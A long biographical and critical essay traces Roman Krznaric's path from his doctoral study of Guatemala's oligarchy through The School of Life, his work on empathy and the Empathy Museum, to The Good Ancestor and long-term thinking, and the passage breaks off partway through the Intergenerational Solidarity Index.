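# Roman Krznaric: from political sociology to public philosophy of long-term thinking

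## Political training and the study of Guatemala's economic elite

Roman Krznaric is an Australian-born public philosopher based in Oxford who writes for a general audience about how to live and how to organise society. His best-known books are *Empathy* (2014), *The Good Ancestor* (2020), on long-term thinking, and *History for Tomorrow* (2024), on learning from the past. He began as a political scientist, and his first large project was a study of the richest families in Guatemala.

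### Education and the doctorate

Krznaric grew up in Sydney and Hong Kong. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and then took a master's degree in Latin American politics at the University of London, according to Engadin Art Talks' profile *Roman Krznaric*. He received his doctorate from the University of Essex, where he submitted *The Worldview of the Oligarchy in Guatemalan Politics* (2003) to the Department of Government.

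Krznaric's publisher, Penguin, describes his doctorate as one in political sociology on its author page, *Roman Krznaric*, while he now writes "political science" on his website's *About Roman* page. The thesis title page has "Ph.D. in Government". Both political sociology and political science are reasonable labels, because his question came from political science and his methods mostly from sociology and anthropology. He asked whether rich elites help or hinder a country's passage from military rule to democracy. Much of the literature he was answering treated elites as rational actors bargaining their way towards elections. He instead tried to reconstruct the worldview of Guatemala's richest families from the way they talked. He took the idea of a worldview from the sociologist Karl Mannheim, meaning the shared and often unspoken assumptions that distinguish a social group.

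In his thesis, Krznaric treats a worldview as a frame within which some choices look obvious and others never come to mind, rather than as a mechanical cause of action. He gives the example of a family that hires armed guards. The family needs money to do so, but money alone doesn't explain why it spends on guards rather than a new car or a holiday in Europe. One also has to know that the family sees itself as part of a persecuted community.

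He also needed a definition of democracy that elections alone would not satisfy. Many scholars used the political scientist Robert Dahl's "polyarchy", which requires regular civilian elections and the rights that make them competitive. Krznaric's model starts from liberty and equality and adds eight values that put them into practice: civil, property, political and minority rights, plus accountability, representation, constraint (the separation of powers) and participation. Guatemala had an elected civilian government from 1986, which was substantial progress towards democracy by Dahl's definition. Under Krznaric's model, a landowner who used private connections to keep land reform out of a peace treaty was still holding democracy back, however fair the elections.

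### Getting to the oligarchs

Krznaric's first work in Guatemala was on human rights with Mayan communities. In *Want to Challenge the Elite?* (Green and Krznaric, 2022), he writes that he had heard from the people who suffered poverty and violence but had heard almost nothing from those whose power kept the system going. In his early research he likewise studied refugees and indigenous and women's organisations. He changed direction because the popular movements of the 1990s, whatever they did for their members, had done little to reduce violence, poverty or racism.

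He used "oligarchy" to mean the small group of interconnected wealthy families that dominates the country's economy and politics. Earlier scholars had counted between 20 and 50 family networks and estimated that 2% of the population owned 72% of the land. The families act together through business associations, especially the confederation CACIF. The civil war lasted thirty-six years and killed more than 200,000 people, most of them indigenous Mayans. During the war, some oligarchs financed death squads and used their own planes to fly soldiers into combat areas.

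None of Krznaric's friends in Guatemala knew any business leaders. In 1996 a contact at the British Embassy gave him the telephone numbers of six association presidents, and after dozens of calls and cancelled meetings he met three of them. When he returned in 2000 and 2002, he wore a suit, carried an elaborate letter from a foreign university and handed out business cards. He asked each interviewee for more names, which worked well because everyone in the elite knew everyone else. He has no doubt that being a white European man helped too.

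Krznaric recorded some thirty interviews, most lasting an hour and a half to two hours and nearly all in Spanish. His thesis lists twenty-six people, five of whom he interviewed twice. Seven interviews were with women and five with business people in their twenties or thirties. All but four of the men had led a major business association, and the sample covered agriculture, commerce, industry and finance. He spoke to almost everyone who had represented the elite in the peace talks, and he deliberately included the businessmen whom other scholars regarded as the leading reformers. He later described the work as seven years of interviewing, counting from his first visit to his last, but the fieldwork itself took five months.

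As a check, Krznaric conducted about thirty further interviews with people including former guerrillas, army officers, United Nations officials, trade unionists and peasant leaders. He left their testimony out of *What The Rich Don't Tell The Poor*, the book that grew out of the thesis, but says there that it strongly influenced his thinking.

Krznaric was courteous in interviews. He avoided sitting directly opposite people, asked few yes-or-no questions, and didn't rush to fill pauses. He chose his words carefully, since a landowner would take "land occupier" or "land invader" as a sign of which side he was on. He found that interviewees stopped talking when he made accusations about human rights or the treatment of workers, but talked freely when he asked about their own lives. He criticized them later, in writing, and refused to print a racist remark without comment because he thought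 this would give the speaker a platform.

This approach raises an ethical problem that Krznaric only partly addresses. His official subject was the business sector's role in the peace negotiations, but by his own later account he was also investigating its support for the army and looking for ways to challenge its power. In the thesis he defends open partisanship as a spur to good scholarship. He was open with his readers, but it is less clear how much he told the people he interviewed.

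### What he found

He examined the elite's conduct in two cases, the first of which was land reform. In 1995 and 1996 the government and the guerrillas negotiated an accord on social, economic and agrarian questions, and the oligarchs feared that it would include the expropriation and redistribution of large estates. They even fought a proposal for the constitution to acknowledge that property has a "social function". They lobbied through published documents and informal ties to the state, and the accord of May 1996 contained no significant land reform. Krznaric found that a modernising wing of the business sector had led this campaign, backed by the old landed families.

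The second case was personal security after the war ended in December 1996. In breach of the peace accords, members of the elite had military intelligence investigate kidnappings of their relatives. They also spent heavily on bodyguards and walled housing compounds. By one estimate he cites, the number of private security agencies rose from 40 to 114 between 1997 and 1999. The industry was barely regulated, and some guards kidnapped the people they were supposed to protect. Olga Alvarado de González, an interviewee who lived in a walled compound, told him that people like her could spend their whole lives in a "crystal capsule", oblivious to how most Guatemalans lived.

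Krznaric calls this the effective privatisation of a civil right. The people with the most power to press for a better police force and less poverty no longer needed either, because they had hired private guards. The argument is good, but its link to the oligarchs in particular is looser than in the land case. Shopkeepers and the middle classes also hired guards, and Krznaric concedes that nobody knew what share of the industry worked for the very rich.

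Krznaric went to Guatemala to study property and had not planned to study security. He found that almost every interviewee had received death threats, escaped a kidnapping attempt, or had a close relative who had been kidnapped or murdered. He had assumed that money and power motivated these people, but he came to think that fear motivated many of them too. Some, he concluded, had backed the army's massacres and the death squads out of fear or a wish for revenge, as well as to protect their assets. He adds that their losses were nothing like those of the Mayan population.

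Several business leaders also told Krznaric that they had used the threat of capital flight to stop increases in taxes or the minimum wage, saying they would close their firms and move to Miami. They told him that they would never have gone, because they had too many family and personal ties in Guatemala. Manuel Ayau Cordón, a founder of the country's Chamber of Industry and of its free-market university, said that business leaders "scare the hell out of the President because he doesn't know enough".

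If that is right, it matters to any finance minister, but the evidence is thin. Green and Krznaric give no count beyond "several", and a person's admission to a sympathetic visitor, years later, that they were bluffing doesn't show what they would have done if their bluff had been called. The thesis also mentions business people who did move their whole families to cities such as Miami because they feared crime. Owners can also move their money abroad without leaving the country themselves.

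### Reformers or chameleons

When Krznaric was writing, the standard recent study of the same elite was Rachel McCleary's *Dictating Democracy* (1999), whose conclusion was far more favourable to them. McCleary argued that landowners had been losing influence since the 1980s to younger business leaders in commerce, finance and industry who were more sympathetic to democratic government. These business leaders supported the move to civilian rule. When President Jorge Serrano dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution in 1993, they joined popular organisations to oppose him, and afterwards they backed the peace talks.

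Krznaric accepts that all of this happened but calls the transformation "largely illusory". Opposing Serrano was a small sacrifice for the elite if it kept American economic sanctions away, and joining the peace talks put them in a position to block land reform. He compares them to chameleons. The book's epigraph is the famous line from Lampedusa's novel *The Leopard*, about a Sicilian aristocracy that lets things change so that things can stay as they are.

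The two accounts differ less than they seem to. McCleary was asking what had changed, while Krznaric says in the thesis that he thought it more revealing to ask what had stayed the same. Anyone looking for continuity in a country as unequal as Guatemala will find it. And businessmen who helped to stop a coup because they feared sanctions still helped to stop it. Krznaric also records that urban business people had grown wary of the army, and that most oligarchs no longer wanted it to have a permanent role in policing.

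Krznaric has the better argument on property. If the reformers were a separate force with different values, the difference should have shown in the land negotiations, but there the reformers led the defence of property. This is one episode, as he admits, but it fits a longer record that includes the reversal of the land reform of the early 1950s and the defeat of tax increases in 1989. Felix Alvarado has since reached a similar conclusion through the kind of structural explanation that Krznaric thought left out the people. Alvarado's *State and Extraction in the Guatemalan Social Formation* traces the country's problems to a state built to extract as much as possible for its elites while they invest as little as possible in everyone else.

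Krznaric acknowledges the limits of his interviews as evidence. The sample was not statistically representative, and it included too few women and young people to support conclusions about either group. He had only five months for the research and remained unsure how to interpret some of what he heard. Interviewees may repeat public relations messages or sanitise their accounts of the past, although he points out that most of his questions concerned recent events and that people can come to believe their own publicity. Many spoke while the government was keeping its distance from business, which probably made them more critical of the state.

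The interviewees who spoke most candidly, on subjects such as dealings with the army or how CACIF gets its way, felt they were on the edge of the elite and were often critical of it. Some of the most damaging testimony therefore comes from the least typical witnesses, which seems a more serious problem than Krznaric allows. He says he used this testimony only to illustrate views he had found more widely, and readers have to take that partly on trust. In his favour, the interviews led him to some conclusions that went against his politics. He had not planned to show the oligarchs as victims, and he had expected, even wanted, to find them closer to the army than they turned out to be.

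He extended the research to economic policy in *The Limits on Pro-Poor Agricultural Trade in Guatemala* (2005), a paper for the United Nations' Human Development Report Office. He examined whether the sugar industry was a modernising business or an oligarchic stronghold, and concluded that the benefits snow peas, a newer export crop, brought to the poor would not last.

### A book in a drawer

Krznaric finished turning the thesis into a book in 2006. He had written it as a series of encounters in which the oligarchs introduce themselves to the reader, but he and the publisher disagreed about the storytelling and parted ways. The manuscript stayed in a filing cabinet until 2022, when Blackbird Collective, an independent imprint, published it with a new preface but no other revisions. In a post announcing the book, Krznaric (2022) said that the interviews had been his introduction to empathy.

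In the preface to *What The Rich Don't Tell The Poor*, Krznaric concedes that the analysis is more than a decade out of date. Since he did the research, the drugs trade has grown and new conflicts have arisen over mining and corruption. He published it anyway because CACIF had kept its influence and many of the people he had met were still prominent. In a *London Review of Books* line quoted on his website's page for the book, Rachel Nolan called it "a revealing set of interviews" with people who generally never speak.

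Krznaric generalises more in the book than in his thesis. In 2003 he wrote that he had no firm basis for assuming that economic elites elsewhere in Latin America thought as Guatemala's did, since hardly anyone had done comparable interviews. In the book he presents the Guatemalan families as a way into understanding the rich "wherever they are". His earlier caution was better founded. The method can be applied in other countries, and perhaps so can some suspicion of the rich when they threaten to leave for Miami.

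### Out of the university

Krznaric taught politics and Latin American studies at Essex, Cambridge and City University, London. TEDxAthens' 2013 profile *Roman Krznaric* also lists sociology among his subjects. His published biographies omit job titles and dates, but he thanks students at Essex and Cambridge in the acknowledgements to his thesis, so he had taught at both by 2003. He had also been a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for Latin American Studies and at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst.

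In the last paragraph of the thesis, Krznaric invokes *An Intimate History of Humanity*, by the Oxford historian Theodore Zeldin, and suggests that the study of elites may need to become more intimate too. He went on to spend three years running projects for Zeldin's foundation, the Oxford Muse, which tried to revive conversation between people separated by class or occupation. Its best-known device was the Conversation Meal. Krznaric told Sophie Roell in *The best books on The Lessons of History* that the organisers invited strangers from different walks of life to sit down together and gave them a Menu of Conversation to get them talking. With Zeldin he also edited *Guide to an Unknown City*, which came out in 2003, and they followed it in 2006 with *Guide to an Unknown University*. The unpublished Guatemalan manuscript, finished in the same period, ends with a chapter called "How to Create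 New Conversations", about helping the oligarchs and other Guatemalans understand each other better, an ambitious aim given what he had shown about how the families kept their land.

In *How Change Happens* (2007), a short report published by Oxfam, Krznaric argued that people who work in development draw on too few explanations of social change. As a result, he wrote, their strategies aim at modest reform, pay too little attention to power and inequality, and largely ignore the environment. He had made a similar criticism of scholars of democratisation. He recommended drawing on a wider range of subjects, including history, politics, economics, psychology and geography. According to the report's abstract, he summarised the approaches in a table of questions for planners to use as a flexible tool. Such a table is more useful for finding what a strategy has missed than for deciding which of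 two conflicting explanations is right.

Oxfam still found the paper useful. In an Oxfam blog post also titled *How Change Happens*, Duncan Green says that Krznaric compared the models of change used in fourteen disciplines, and names the paper as one of two main sources for the charity's own work on the subject. That work included case studies of South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign and the 1997 treaty banning landmines.

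## The School of Life, the Empathy Museum and the books on how to live

After leaving the Oxford Muse in 2006, Krznaric taught classes on the art of living in his kitchen. He covered love, time, work and empathy through the cultural history of each. The classes later moved to the QI Club in Oxford, where he had people draw "love maps" of the different kinds of love in their lives. He described the classes in an October 2012 interview with the philosopher Jules Evans, and said he had given up university work because he had come to believe that the biggest changes in history came from empathy changing how individuals relate to each other, rather than from new laws or institutions. He later softened this view, which was an odd one for someone who had spent years studying families who kept their land by influencing a treaty.

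### A shop in Bloomsbury

In 2007 the writer Alain de Botton, who knew of Krznaric's work at the Oxford Muse, contacted him about setting up a "university of life". It opened in London in 2008 as The School of Life, in a small shop at 70 Marchmont Street. In *What's the meaning of life?*, Eyre (2008) describes bookshelves arranged by predicament, including one for people who had fallen unexpectedly in love. A six-week course on love cost £195 and a session with an expert £50. The school also held Sunday sermons and dinners with set topics of conversation.

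The School of Life's first director was Sophie Howarth, who had run public events at Tate Modern. In *The school of life Education*, Howarth complained that anyone who asked a British university or museum for a course in "how to live" would be politely turned away. She chose five subjects (work, play, family, politics and love) and recruited writers, artists, academics and psychotherapists to teach them. She named Zeldin's conversation meals among her influences.

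Howarth asked Krznaric to develop the course on work, and he wrote a 100,000-word handbook for it. He shared the politics course with the academic Maurice Glasman. Krznaric told Evans that Mark Vernon and de Botton had done most of the love course, and KPBS (2008) also described it as Vernon's, though accounts of Krznaric's career sometimes include it among his courses. By October 2012 he was less involved in the school because he was writing another book, but he still taught there.

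His account also settles a discrepancy in his biographies. Pan Macmillan called him a co-founder of the school, Kirkus Reviews (2013) called him its founder, and Morris, in the *Independent* interview *Empathy Museum*, called him one of several founders. Evans's description, "founding faculty member", is the accurate one. Krznaric helped to prepare the school before it opened, but de Botton had proposed it to him, and Howarth was what Krznaric called the "driving force" behind its approach. Times Higher Education's *Truth, beauty...idleness* likewise names only de Botton and Howarth as founders.

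The biographies also cite a description of Krznaric from *The Observer*, but its wording varies. Pan Macmillan's page, written before January 2012, says the newspaper named him one of Britain's leading "lifestyle thinkers". TEDxAthens changed this to "lifestyle philosophers" in 2013, and later biographies from the Royal Society of Arts and Profile Books use "popular philosophers". RNZ's *Modern Day Philosophy* (2016) introduced him simply as one of Britain's leading philosophers, without mentioning the newspaper. None of these sources gives the article's date or headline, and the original has not been found. The oldest wording is probably the closest to it. Krznaric told Evans that he didn't really think of himself as a philosopher.

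About 50,000 people attended the school in its first four years. When Evans mentioned the complaint that it was commercial and obsessed with lifestyle, Krznaric denied that it was commercial but conceded that the people who attended had little sense of owning the place together. He wanted philosophy clubs to become movements for social change, as the Circle of Tchaikovsky had helped to inspire socialists and anarchists in nineteenth-century Russia. He defended the prices by pointing out that a course cost far less than an Open University degree, though the school's courses lasted only six weeks.

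### Two books on living and working

Some sources date *The Wonderbox* to 2011, including Reviews in History's *The Wonderbox*. But Pan Macmillan's page announced the book for January 2012, and Evans counted it among the books Krznaric had brought out that year, so 2012 is the better date. The American edition followed in 2014 as *How Should We Live?*

The title refers to the Renaissance cabinet of curiosities. In twelve chapters on subjects such as love, work, time, travel and death, Krznaric argues that much of what Westerners take for granted about how to live is an accident of history, and that the past offers many alternatives. He calls this deliberate use of past cases to inform present decisions "applied history", a phrase central to The Marginalian's (2013) account of the book.

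In the chapter on love, for example, Krznaric credits the ancient Greeks with six kinds of love. *Eros* resembled modern romantic love, *philia* was the love between friends and family, and *agape* extended to the whole community. *Pragma* was the mature love of long-term partners, *philautia* was love of oneself, and *ludus* was the playful affection of flirting. Modern Westerners use one word for all of these, and he thinks this impoverishes their idea of love. The list simplifies the history, since *ludus* is a Latin word, but readers who expect one partner to supply all six may still find it useful.

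The reviewer for Reviews in History, at University College Cork, admired the chapter on death but thought that Krznaric treated many of his historical figures too briefly and seemed to have picked them to illustrate positions he already held. That is a serious fault in applied history, because an author who chooses only the lives that fit a lesson cannot learn from the past that the lesson is wrong. Kirkus Reviews approvingly called the book a "sophisticated pep talk".

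*How to Find Fulfilling Work* (2012) was one of six self-help books that launched a School of Life series. Krznaric recommends becoming a "wide achiever", who develops several kinds of work, rather than a "high achiever", who climbs as far as possible in one. In a post introducing the book, he mentions a woman whose thirtieth birthday present to herself was to try thirty different jobs in a year. Her example is hard to copy, because most people who are unhappy at work also need the wages. Krznaric knew that not everyone starts out comfortable, and the first chapter opens with Rob Archer, who grew up on a Liverpool housing estate with 50% unemployment.

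De Botton was more cautious on this. In a short essay printed with Eyre's report, he observed that people had begun to expect work to make them happy only about fifty years earlier, and suggested that some would do better to understand their present job than to leave it. His advice suits people who would lose a great deal by starting again, while Krznaric's suits those with transferable skills.

### Empathy and outrospection

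Krznaric's next book was *Empathy* (2014), first subtitled *A Handbook for Revolution* and later *Why It Matters, and How to Get It*. He has traced his interest in the subject to his Guatemalan research. In 2022 he wrote that talking to the oligarchs forced him to see the world from the perspective of people whose racism and support for death squads he deeply disagreed with.

He had already coined a word for this kind of learning, "outrospection", which means getting to know oneself by exploring other people's lives. He contrasts it with introspection, which he thinks a century of psychoanalysis has overdone. An animated version of his lecture on the idea introduced it to a wide audience, helped by coverage such as Brain Pickings' *The Age of Outrospection* (2012). His models in *The Wonderbox* included St Francis of Assisi and George Orwell, who both tried living as poorer people did. In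 *Empathy* he turned the idea into six habits for readers to acquire, according to Penguin Random House's *Empathy* page.

The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of empathy, which Krznaric (2015) takes from psychology textbooks in his Friends of the Earth paper *The Empathy Effect*. Affective empathy is sharing or mirroring another person's emotion. An adult who sees a child's anguished face and feels anguish too has affective empathy, while one who feels pity has only sympathy. Cognitive empathy is understanding another person's outlook by imagining oneself in their position. Someone who passes a woman begging in the street and tries to imagine sleeping out in winter and being ignored by passers-by is using cognitive empathy.

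Krznaric thinks that people overlook cognitive empathy and that it matters more for social change. One reason he gives is that well-meaning people send old blankets and teddy bears to earthquake survivors who need sanitation or trauma counselling, because they feel for the survivors without working out their situation. He also traces much prejudice and violence to a failure to take the other side's perspective, as when British colonisers in Australia believed they were bringing civilisation to people who saw an invasion.

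Krznaric relies heavily on the psychologist Daniel Batson for evidence that perspective-taking changes behaviour. In one experiment, two groups of American students listened to a recording of a woman whose parents had just died in a car crash. Batson told one group to attend to the facts and the other to imagine the woman's feelings. The second group reported more empathy and offered more time and money to help her. This is good evidence that deliberately imagining a stranger's feelings can lead people to help, at least in a laboratory and when helping takes only a modest amount of time or money.

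Krznaric also warns of an "empathy deficit", Barack Obama's phrase. He writes that empathy in the United States has fallen by nearly half in thirty years. The figure comes from a study that combined 72 samples of college students, nearly 14,000 in all, who rated their own empathy. Krznaric advises caution with self-reported scores, but he applies a result about students to the whole country.

### The campaign against slavery

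In *Welcome to the empathy wars*, an article for openDemocracy, Krznaric uses the British campaign against the slave trade as his main evidence that empathy can work on a mass scale. In the 1780s, when planters were working half a million enslaved Africans to death on British sugar plantations in the Caribbean, abolitionists tried to make the British public imagine a slave's life. They printed tens of thousands of copies of a poster of a crowded slave ship, published testimony about the violence and had former slaves speak at public meetings. Protests, petitions and a boycott of slave-grown sugar followed. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and voted to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

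Krznaric takes his account from Adam Hochschild's *Bury the Chains*, which describes a "sudden upswelling" of empathy and the first time that large numbers of people stayed outraged for years over someone else's rights. Krznaric also mentions slave revolts and the falling profits of the slave economy, and doesn't claim that empathy alone ended slavery. He now argues that cognitive empathy makes the public consider people it had ignored, and that laws and rights are needed to make that change last.

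The case shows that people can come to care about strangers across an ocean, but it is weaker evidence for cognitive empathy in particular. A drawing of bodies packed into a hold, or a description of a flogging, can horrify someone who has learned nothing about what the captives believed or hoped for. The talks by former slaves must have conveyed more of that, but Krznaric credits the whole campaign to cognitive empathy.

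A single success also cannot show how much empathy contributed. More than forty years passed between the first posters and the vote to end slavery, and the revolts and falling profits occurred in the same decades. France first abolished slavery in 1794, after the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue had rebelled, without a popular campaign on the British scale. To separate the causes, Krznaric would need to compare countries and include campaigns that aroused as much empathy but failed.

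The link is easier to follow in his second example. During the Second World War, more than a million British children left the cities for the countryside, where fairly well-off families looked after children who had rickets, lice and no proper shoes. Women's organisations protested and lobbied, and the government improved children's health care, nutrition and education while still at war. These children, however, were British and lived in the families' own homes.

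### The near and the few

That is the sort of case in which Paul Bloom, a psychologist then at Yale, would expect empathy to work. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which picks out certain people in the here and now and leaves everyone else in the dark. In *Empathy and Its Discontents*, Bloom (2017) adds that it is "innumerate" and can motivate cruelty. The more people feel for a victim, for instance, the more harshly they may want to punish the offender. He recommends compassion instead.

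The philosopher Peter Singer has made a similar case, citing an experiment about donations. Researchers showed one group a photograph of a child, with her name and age, and asked for money towards a $300,000 treatment that would save her life. They showed another group eight children whom the same sum would save. People gave more for the one child than for the eight.

Krznaric agrees that one should save the eight, but replies that Bloom and Singer attack affective empathy and neglect cognitive empathy. In a public discussion in Oxford he put the slavery case to Singer, who by Krznaric's account hesitated and then agreed that cognitive empathy can make a difference. Marianne LaFrance made much the same point against Bloom in the *Boston Review*, arguing that imagining oneself in someone's situation is not the same as feeling their pain.

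Bloom draws this distinction too. In a passage quoted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy*, he describes cognitive empathy as the "more coldblooded process" of assessing what other people think and plan. He considers it morally neutral, since con men and psychopaths can be very good at it. Current Affairs' *Empathy Probably a Good Thing* (2017) answers that this neutrality hardly matters, because the people who recommend cognitive empathy also recommend compassion. If so, compassion deserves some of the credit that Krznaric gives to empathy. Krznaric himself gives an example of empathy without compassion when he criticises "empathy marketing" as stepping into other people's shoes "in order to sell them another pair". Companies that use it train their sales staff to see things as customers do.

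Bloom's charge of bias also applies to cognitive empathy more than Krznaric acknowledges. People still have to choose whose position to imagine, and nobody can imagine a million outlooks at once. Krznaric says that cognitive and affective empathy are closely intertwined, and Batson's students felt more for the woman once they had tried to imagine her experience. Krznaric proposes to overcome distance by giving strangers a face and a personal story, but the donors had both for the single child.

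Krznaric grants that bias towards people like oneself is common and calls for a deliberate effort to learn about different lives. Persson and Savulescu (2017) make a more careful version of this argument in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*. They concede that empathy cannot extend to large numbers of people and favours those who are close. But they argue that people can use reason to direct their empathy and partly correct it, because they can choose what to imagine. This seems the best defence available, though it still relies on reason to decide who deserves attention, which is much of what Bloom wanted.

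New Matilda's *Roman Krznaric And The Besieged Idea Of Empathy* asked him how anyone could empathise with people they never see, such as refugees in a closed camp on a Pacific island. "The answer is it's damn difficult," he said. He was more convincing about empathising with opponents. He said he had been completely wrong about how the Guatemalan oligarchs saw the world, and that listening to them had made him wiser about what would change the country. Bloom's objection hardly applies to this use of cognitive empathy, which requires no fellow feeling and can work without making the listener kinder.

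### The Empathy Museum

Krznaric told Evans in 2012 that he wanted to found an empathy museum, perhaps starting online, with kits that people could download to run their own events. One model was the Human Library, a Danish project in which visitors borrow a person to talk to rather than a book to read. The museum, which has no permanent building, opened in September 2015 at London's Totally Thames festival. The artist Clare Patey directs it. Krznaric also set up the online Empathy Library, which reviews hundreds of books and films about other people's lives.

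The best-known exhibit is *A Mile in My Shoes*, a shoe shop inside a giant shoebox. Visitors swap their shoes for a stranger's, put on headphones and go for a walk while the owner tells them about his or her life. At the Perth festival in 2016, one of the speakers was a Tamil man who had spent time in Australian immigration detention. The museum collects new shoes and stories as it travels, and now has more than 350 pairs.

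By 2018 the Empathy Museum had appeared in Britain, Belgium, Australia, Brazil, the United States and Siberia, and started a podcast of the stories. Later stops included Latvia, Slovenia, Italy and Germany. Attendance figures are scarce, but in ten days in Worcester in 2018, nearly a thousand visitors borrowed shoes and the museum collected seventeen local stories. Its showings are documented up to 2021, when it visited Cluj-Napoca in Romania. It is unclear whether the museum was still touring in 2025 or 2026.

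No evaluation of the exhibit's effects has come to light either. Krznaric told New Matilda that many studies show people acting more generously towards someone whose perspective they have tried to imagine, but those he describes in most detail are laboratory experiments. In his Friends of the Earth paper, he reports follow-up research on a comparable exhibition, Dialogue in the Dark, in which blind and partially sighted guides lead visitors through complete darkness. 80% of those visitors said it had changed how they thought and behaved towards visually impaired people. That result is self-reported, and no one seems to have put a similar question to the people who walked in borrowed shoes.

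### Seizing the day together

Krznaric once drew up seventeen ways to seize the day for a School of Life project called Carpe Diem Daily. He returned to the idea in his last book of this period, *Carpe Diem Regained* (2017), where he tells the history of the Roman poet Horace's phrase and argues that consumer culture, social media and the mindfulness industry have hijacked it.

He also argues that people can seize the day together. Horace's *carpe* addresses one person, so Krznaric offers a plural, *carpamus diem*, "let's seize the day together". He thinks, for example, that people can tackle the ecological crisis only by acting in this spirit. With this idea he responds to his own complaint that the movement for practical philosophy had been too concerned with lifestyle. But a movement, unlike a person deciding to change jobs, has to agree on what to do and who will make the sacrifices,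 and its members can share a sense of urgency without agreeing on either. To promote the paperback, Krznaric released nine digital postcards with quotations from writers such as Maya Angelou and Albert Camus, for readers to share on social media.

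## The Good Ancestor and duties to future generations

In the summer of 2018 Krznaric told readers of his blog that he was writing about long-term thinking and "trying to walk in the shoes of future generations". The next spring, in *Have We Colonised The Future?* (2019), he called empathy with future generations a great challenge and asked anyone with an answer to let him know. The question was especially hard for him because he had learned what the Guatemalan oligarchs thought by talking to them, and he could not talk to people who had not been born. Cognitive empathy easily goes wrong without that kind of check.

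Krznaric published *The Good Ancestor: How to Think Long Term in a Short-Term World* in July 2020. The title echoes Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine and asked in a 1977 speech, "Are we being good ancestors?" Krznaric told Darmody, in *A Conversation with Roman Krznaric*, that he came across the idea through the Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that encourages people to think in centuries and millennia. He uses "good ancestor" to mean someone whose choices take account of the people who will live after them.

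### The colonised future

Krznaric grew up in Australia, which Britain colonised as *terra nullius*, nobody's land, although people already lived there. He thinks rich countries now treat the future as *tempus nullius*, nobody's time. "We treat the future like a distant colonial outpost devoid of people," he wrote in 2019, meaning a place to dump ecological damage, technological risk, nuclear waste and public debt. The version in Krznaric's book, which Green (2020) quotes in *How to be a Good Ancestor*, leaves out debt. The comparison is better without it, because future taxpayers will owe much of the debt to other people alive at the time, while nuclear waste is simply a burden.

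Unlike people in a colony, the unborn can't resist. In FUTURES Podcast's *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, Krznaric points out that they can't block a bridge like civil rights protesters and have no say in elections or markets. He had taught democratic government for years before it occurred to him that democracies disenfranchise future generations as they once did women and slaves. By the estimates he uses, 100 billion people lived and died in the past 50,000 years, and nearly seven trillion will be born in the next 50,000 if this century's birth rate continues.

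The analogy with colonies is limited because the present generation also leaves its successors things of value. Krznaric himself lists farming, cities and medical discoveries among the gifts of the past. To show that one generation has wronged the next, he would have to weigh what that generation leaves against what it uses up.

Governments do a version of this sum when they discount, giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At 3.5% a year, £100 of benefit in fifty years' time counts as about £18 today. Krznaric exaggerates when he says that benefits beyond fifty years count for nothing, but after a century the same £100 counts as only about £3. Economists defend discounting by arguing that future people will have more wealth and better technology. Krznaric replies that no amount of money can reverse the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. That is a good answer for losses nobody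 can undo, but it doesn't show that governments should stop discounting the benefits of a new road.

Krznaric traces short-termism partly to the "marshmallow brain", named after an experiment in which children could earn a second marshmallow by leaving the first uneaten for fifteen minutes. People also have an "acorn brain", which plans for the long term. A chimpanzee, by contrast, will strip a stick to fish for termites but won't make a dozen and set them aside for next week. Since humans can think in both the short and long term, Krznaric puts much of the blame on culture and institutions, from clocks with second hands to share prices and election cycles. He therefore proposes new habits of mind and new institutions.

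### Six ways to think long term

Triodos' *Q&A with Roman Krznaric* briefly defines the book's six ways of thinking. The first is "deep-time humility", which means grasping that human history is an eyeblink in cosmic time. European geologists began to show only in the late eighteenth century that the Earth was far older than the 6,000 years scholars had calculated from the Bible. Krznaric admits that the discovery has not made people more patient. He says artists have depicted deep time for two hundred years, but the factory clock and the iPhone have had more influence.

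People with a "legacy mindset" want posterity to remember them well. A Russian oligarch who pays for a gallery wing has a narrow version of this mindset, as does a parent who thinks only of what to leave the children. Krznaric wants people to consider strangers too, and borrows the Māori idea of *whakapapa*, a chain of descent connecting the living with the dead and the unborn. "Intergenerational justice" concerns what the living owe to those who come later. Krznaric cites some Native American peoples who judge a decision by its effects on the seventh generation, and he adapts the Golden Rule so that people treat future generations as they would have wanted past ones to treat them.

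"Cathedral thinking" means planning projects that will outlast the people who start them. Greta Thunberg has used the phrase about climate change. One of Krznaric's modern examples is the Svalbard seed vault in the Arctic, which holds more than a million seeds in a bunker designed to last a thousand years. He also likes the example of the London sewers that Joseph Bazalgette built after the Great Stink of 1858, which are still in use. But Parliament passed the emergency legislation only once the smell and disease had become intolerable. The case shows that people can build generously for the future once a crisis forces them to build something, but Krznaric needs more than that if he wants them to act before the crisis.

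"Holistic forecasting" means considering several paths for a whole civilisation, including breakdown and radical transformation, rather than, say, only the market for one company. Krznaric cites the UN climate panel, some of whose sea-level projections extend five hundred years ahead. Finally, he argues that people need a "transcendent goal" and proposes "one-planet thriving", which means using resources no faster than the Earth can regenerate them and creating no more waste than it can absorb. By the estimate he uses, humanity consumes 1.6 Earths a year.

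Long-term thinking can serve bad ends, so its goal matters. Krznaric notes that Hitler wanted a thousand-year Reich and that North Korea's rulers have planned carefully to keep power in one family. A former head of Goldman Sachs described the bank as "long-term greedy".

Krznaric calls people who are trying to build long-term thinking into politics, economics and culture "time rebels". Some are campaigners, such as the lawyers and young plaintiffs of Our Children's Trust, who seek a legal right to a healthy atmosphere for current and future generations. Others are artists, such as Katie Paterson. Every year since 2014, a writer has deposited a book in her Future Library, to remain unread until 2114, when the organisers will print all hundred on paper from trees now growing outside Oslo. Krznaric concedes that few people recognise these efforts as one movement. He also includes Black Lives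 Matter and transhumanists, who want to re-engineer the human body and mind, and it is hard to see what programme these two groups could share beyond an interest in the future.

### Do democracies plan better?

Some people who share Krznaric's worries think elections are the problem. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote that "only an enlightened despot" could push through the measures this century needs. To test this idea, Krznaric used the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which the scientist Jamie McQuilkin began as a thesis at the University of Iceland. In *Doing Justice to the Future* (2018), McQuilkin defined intergenerational solidarity as investments or sacrifices meant to increase or sustain the wellbeing of future generations. Krznaric published a revised version of the index in *The Good Ancestor*.

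According to the Intergenerational Solidarity Index's *About the Index*, the revised version has three groups of three indicators:

- Environmental: change in forest cover, carbon footprint relative to national income, and the share of energy from renewable and nuclear sources.
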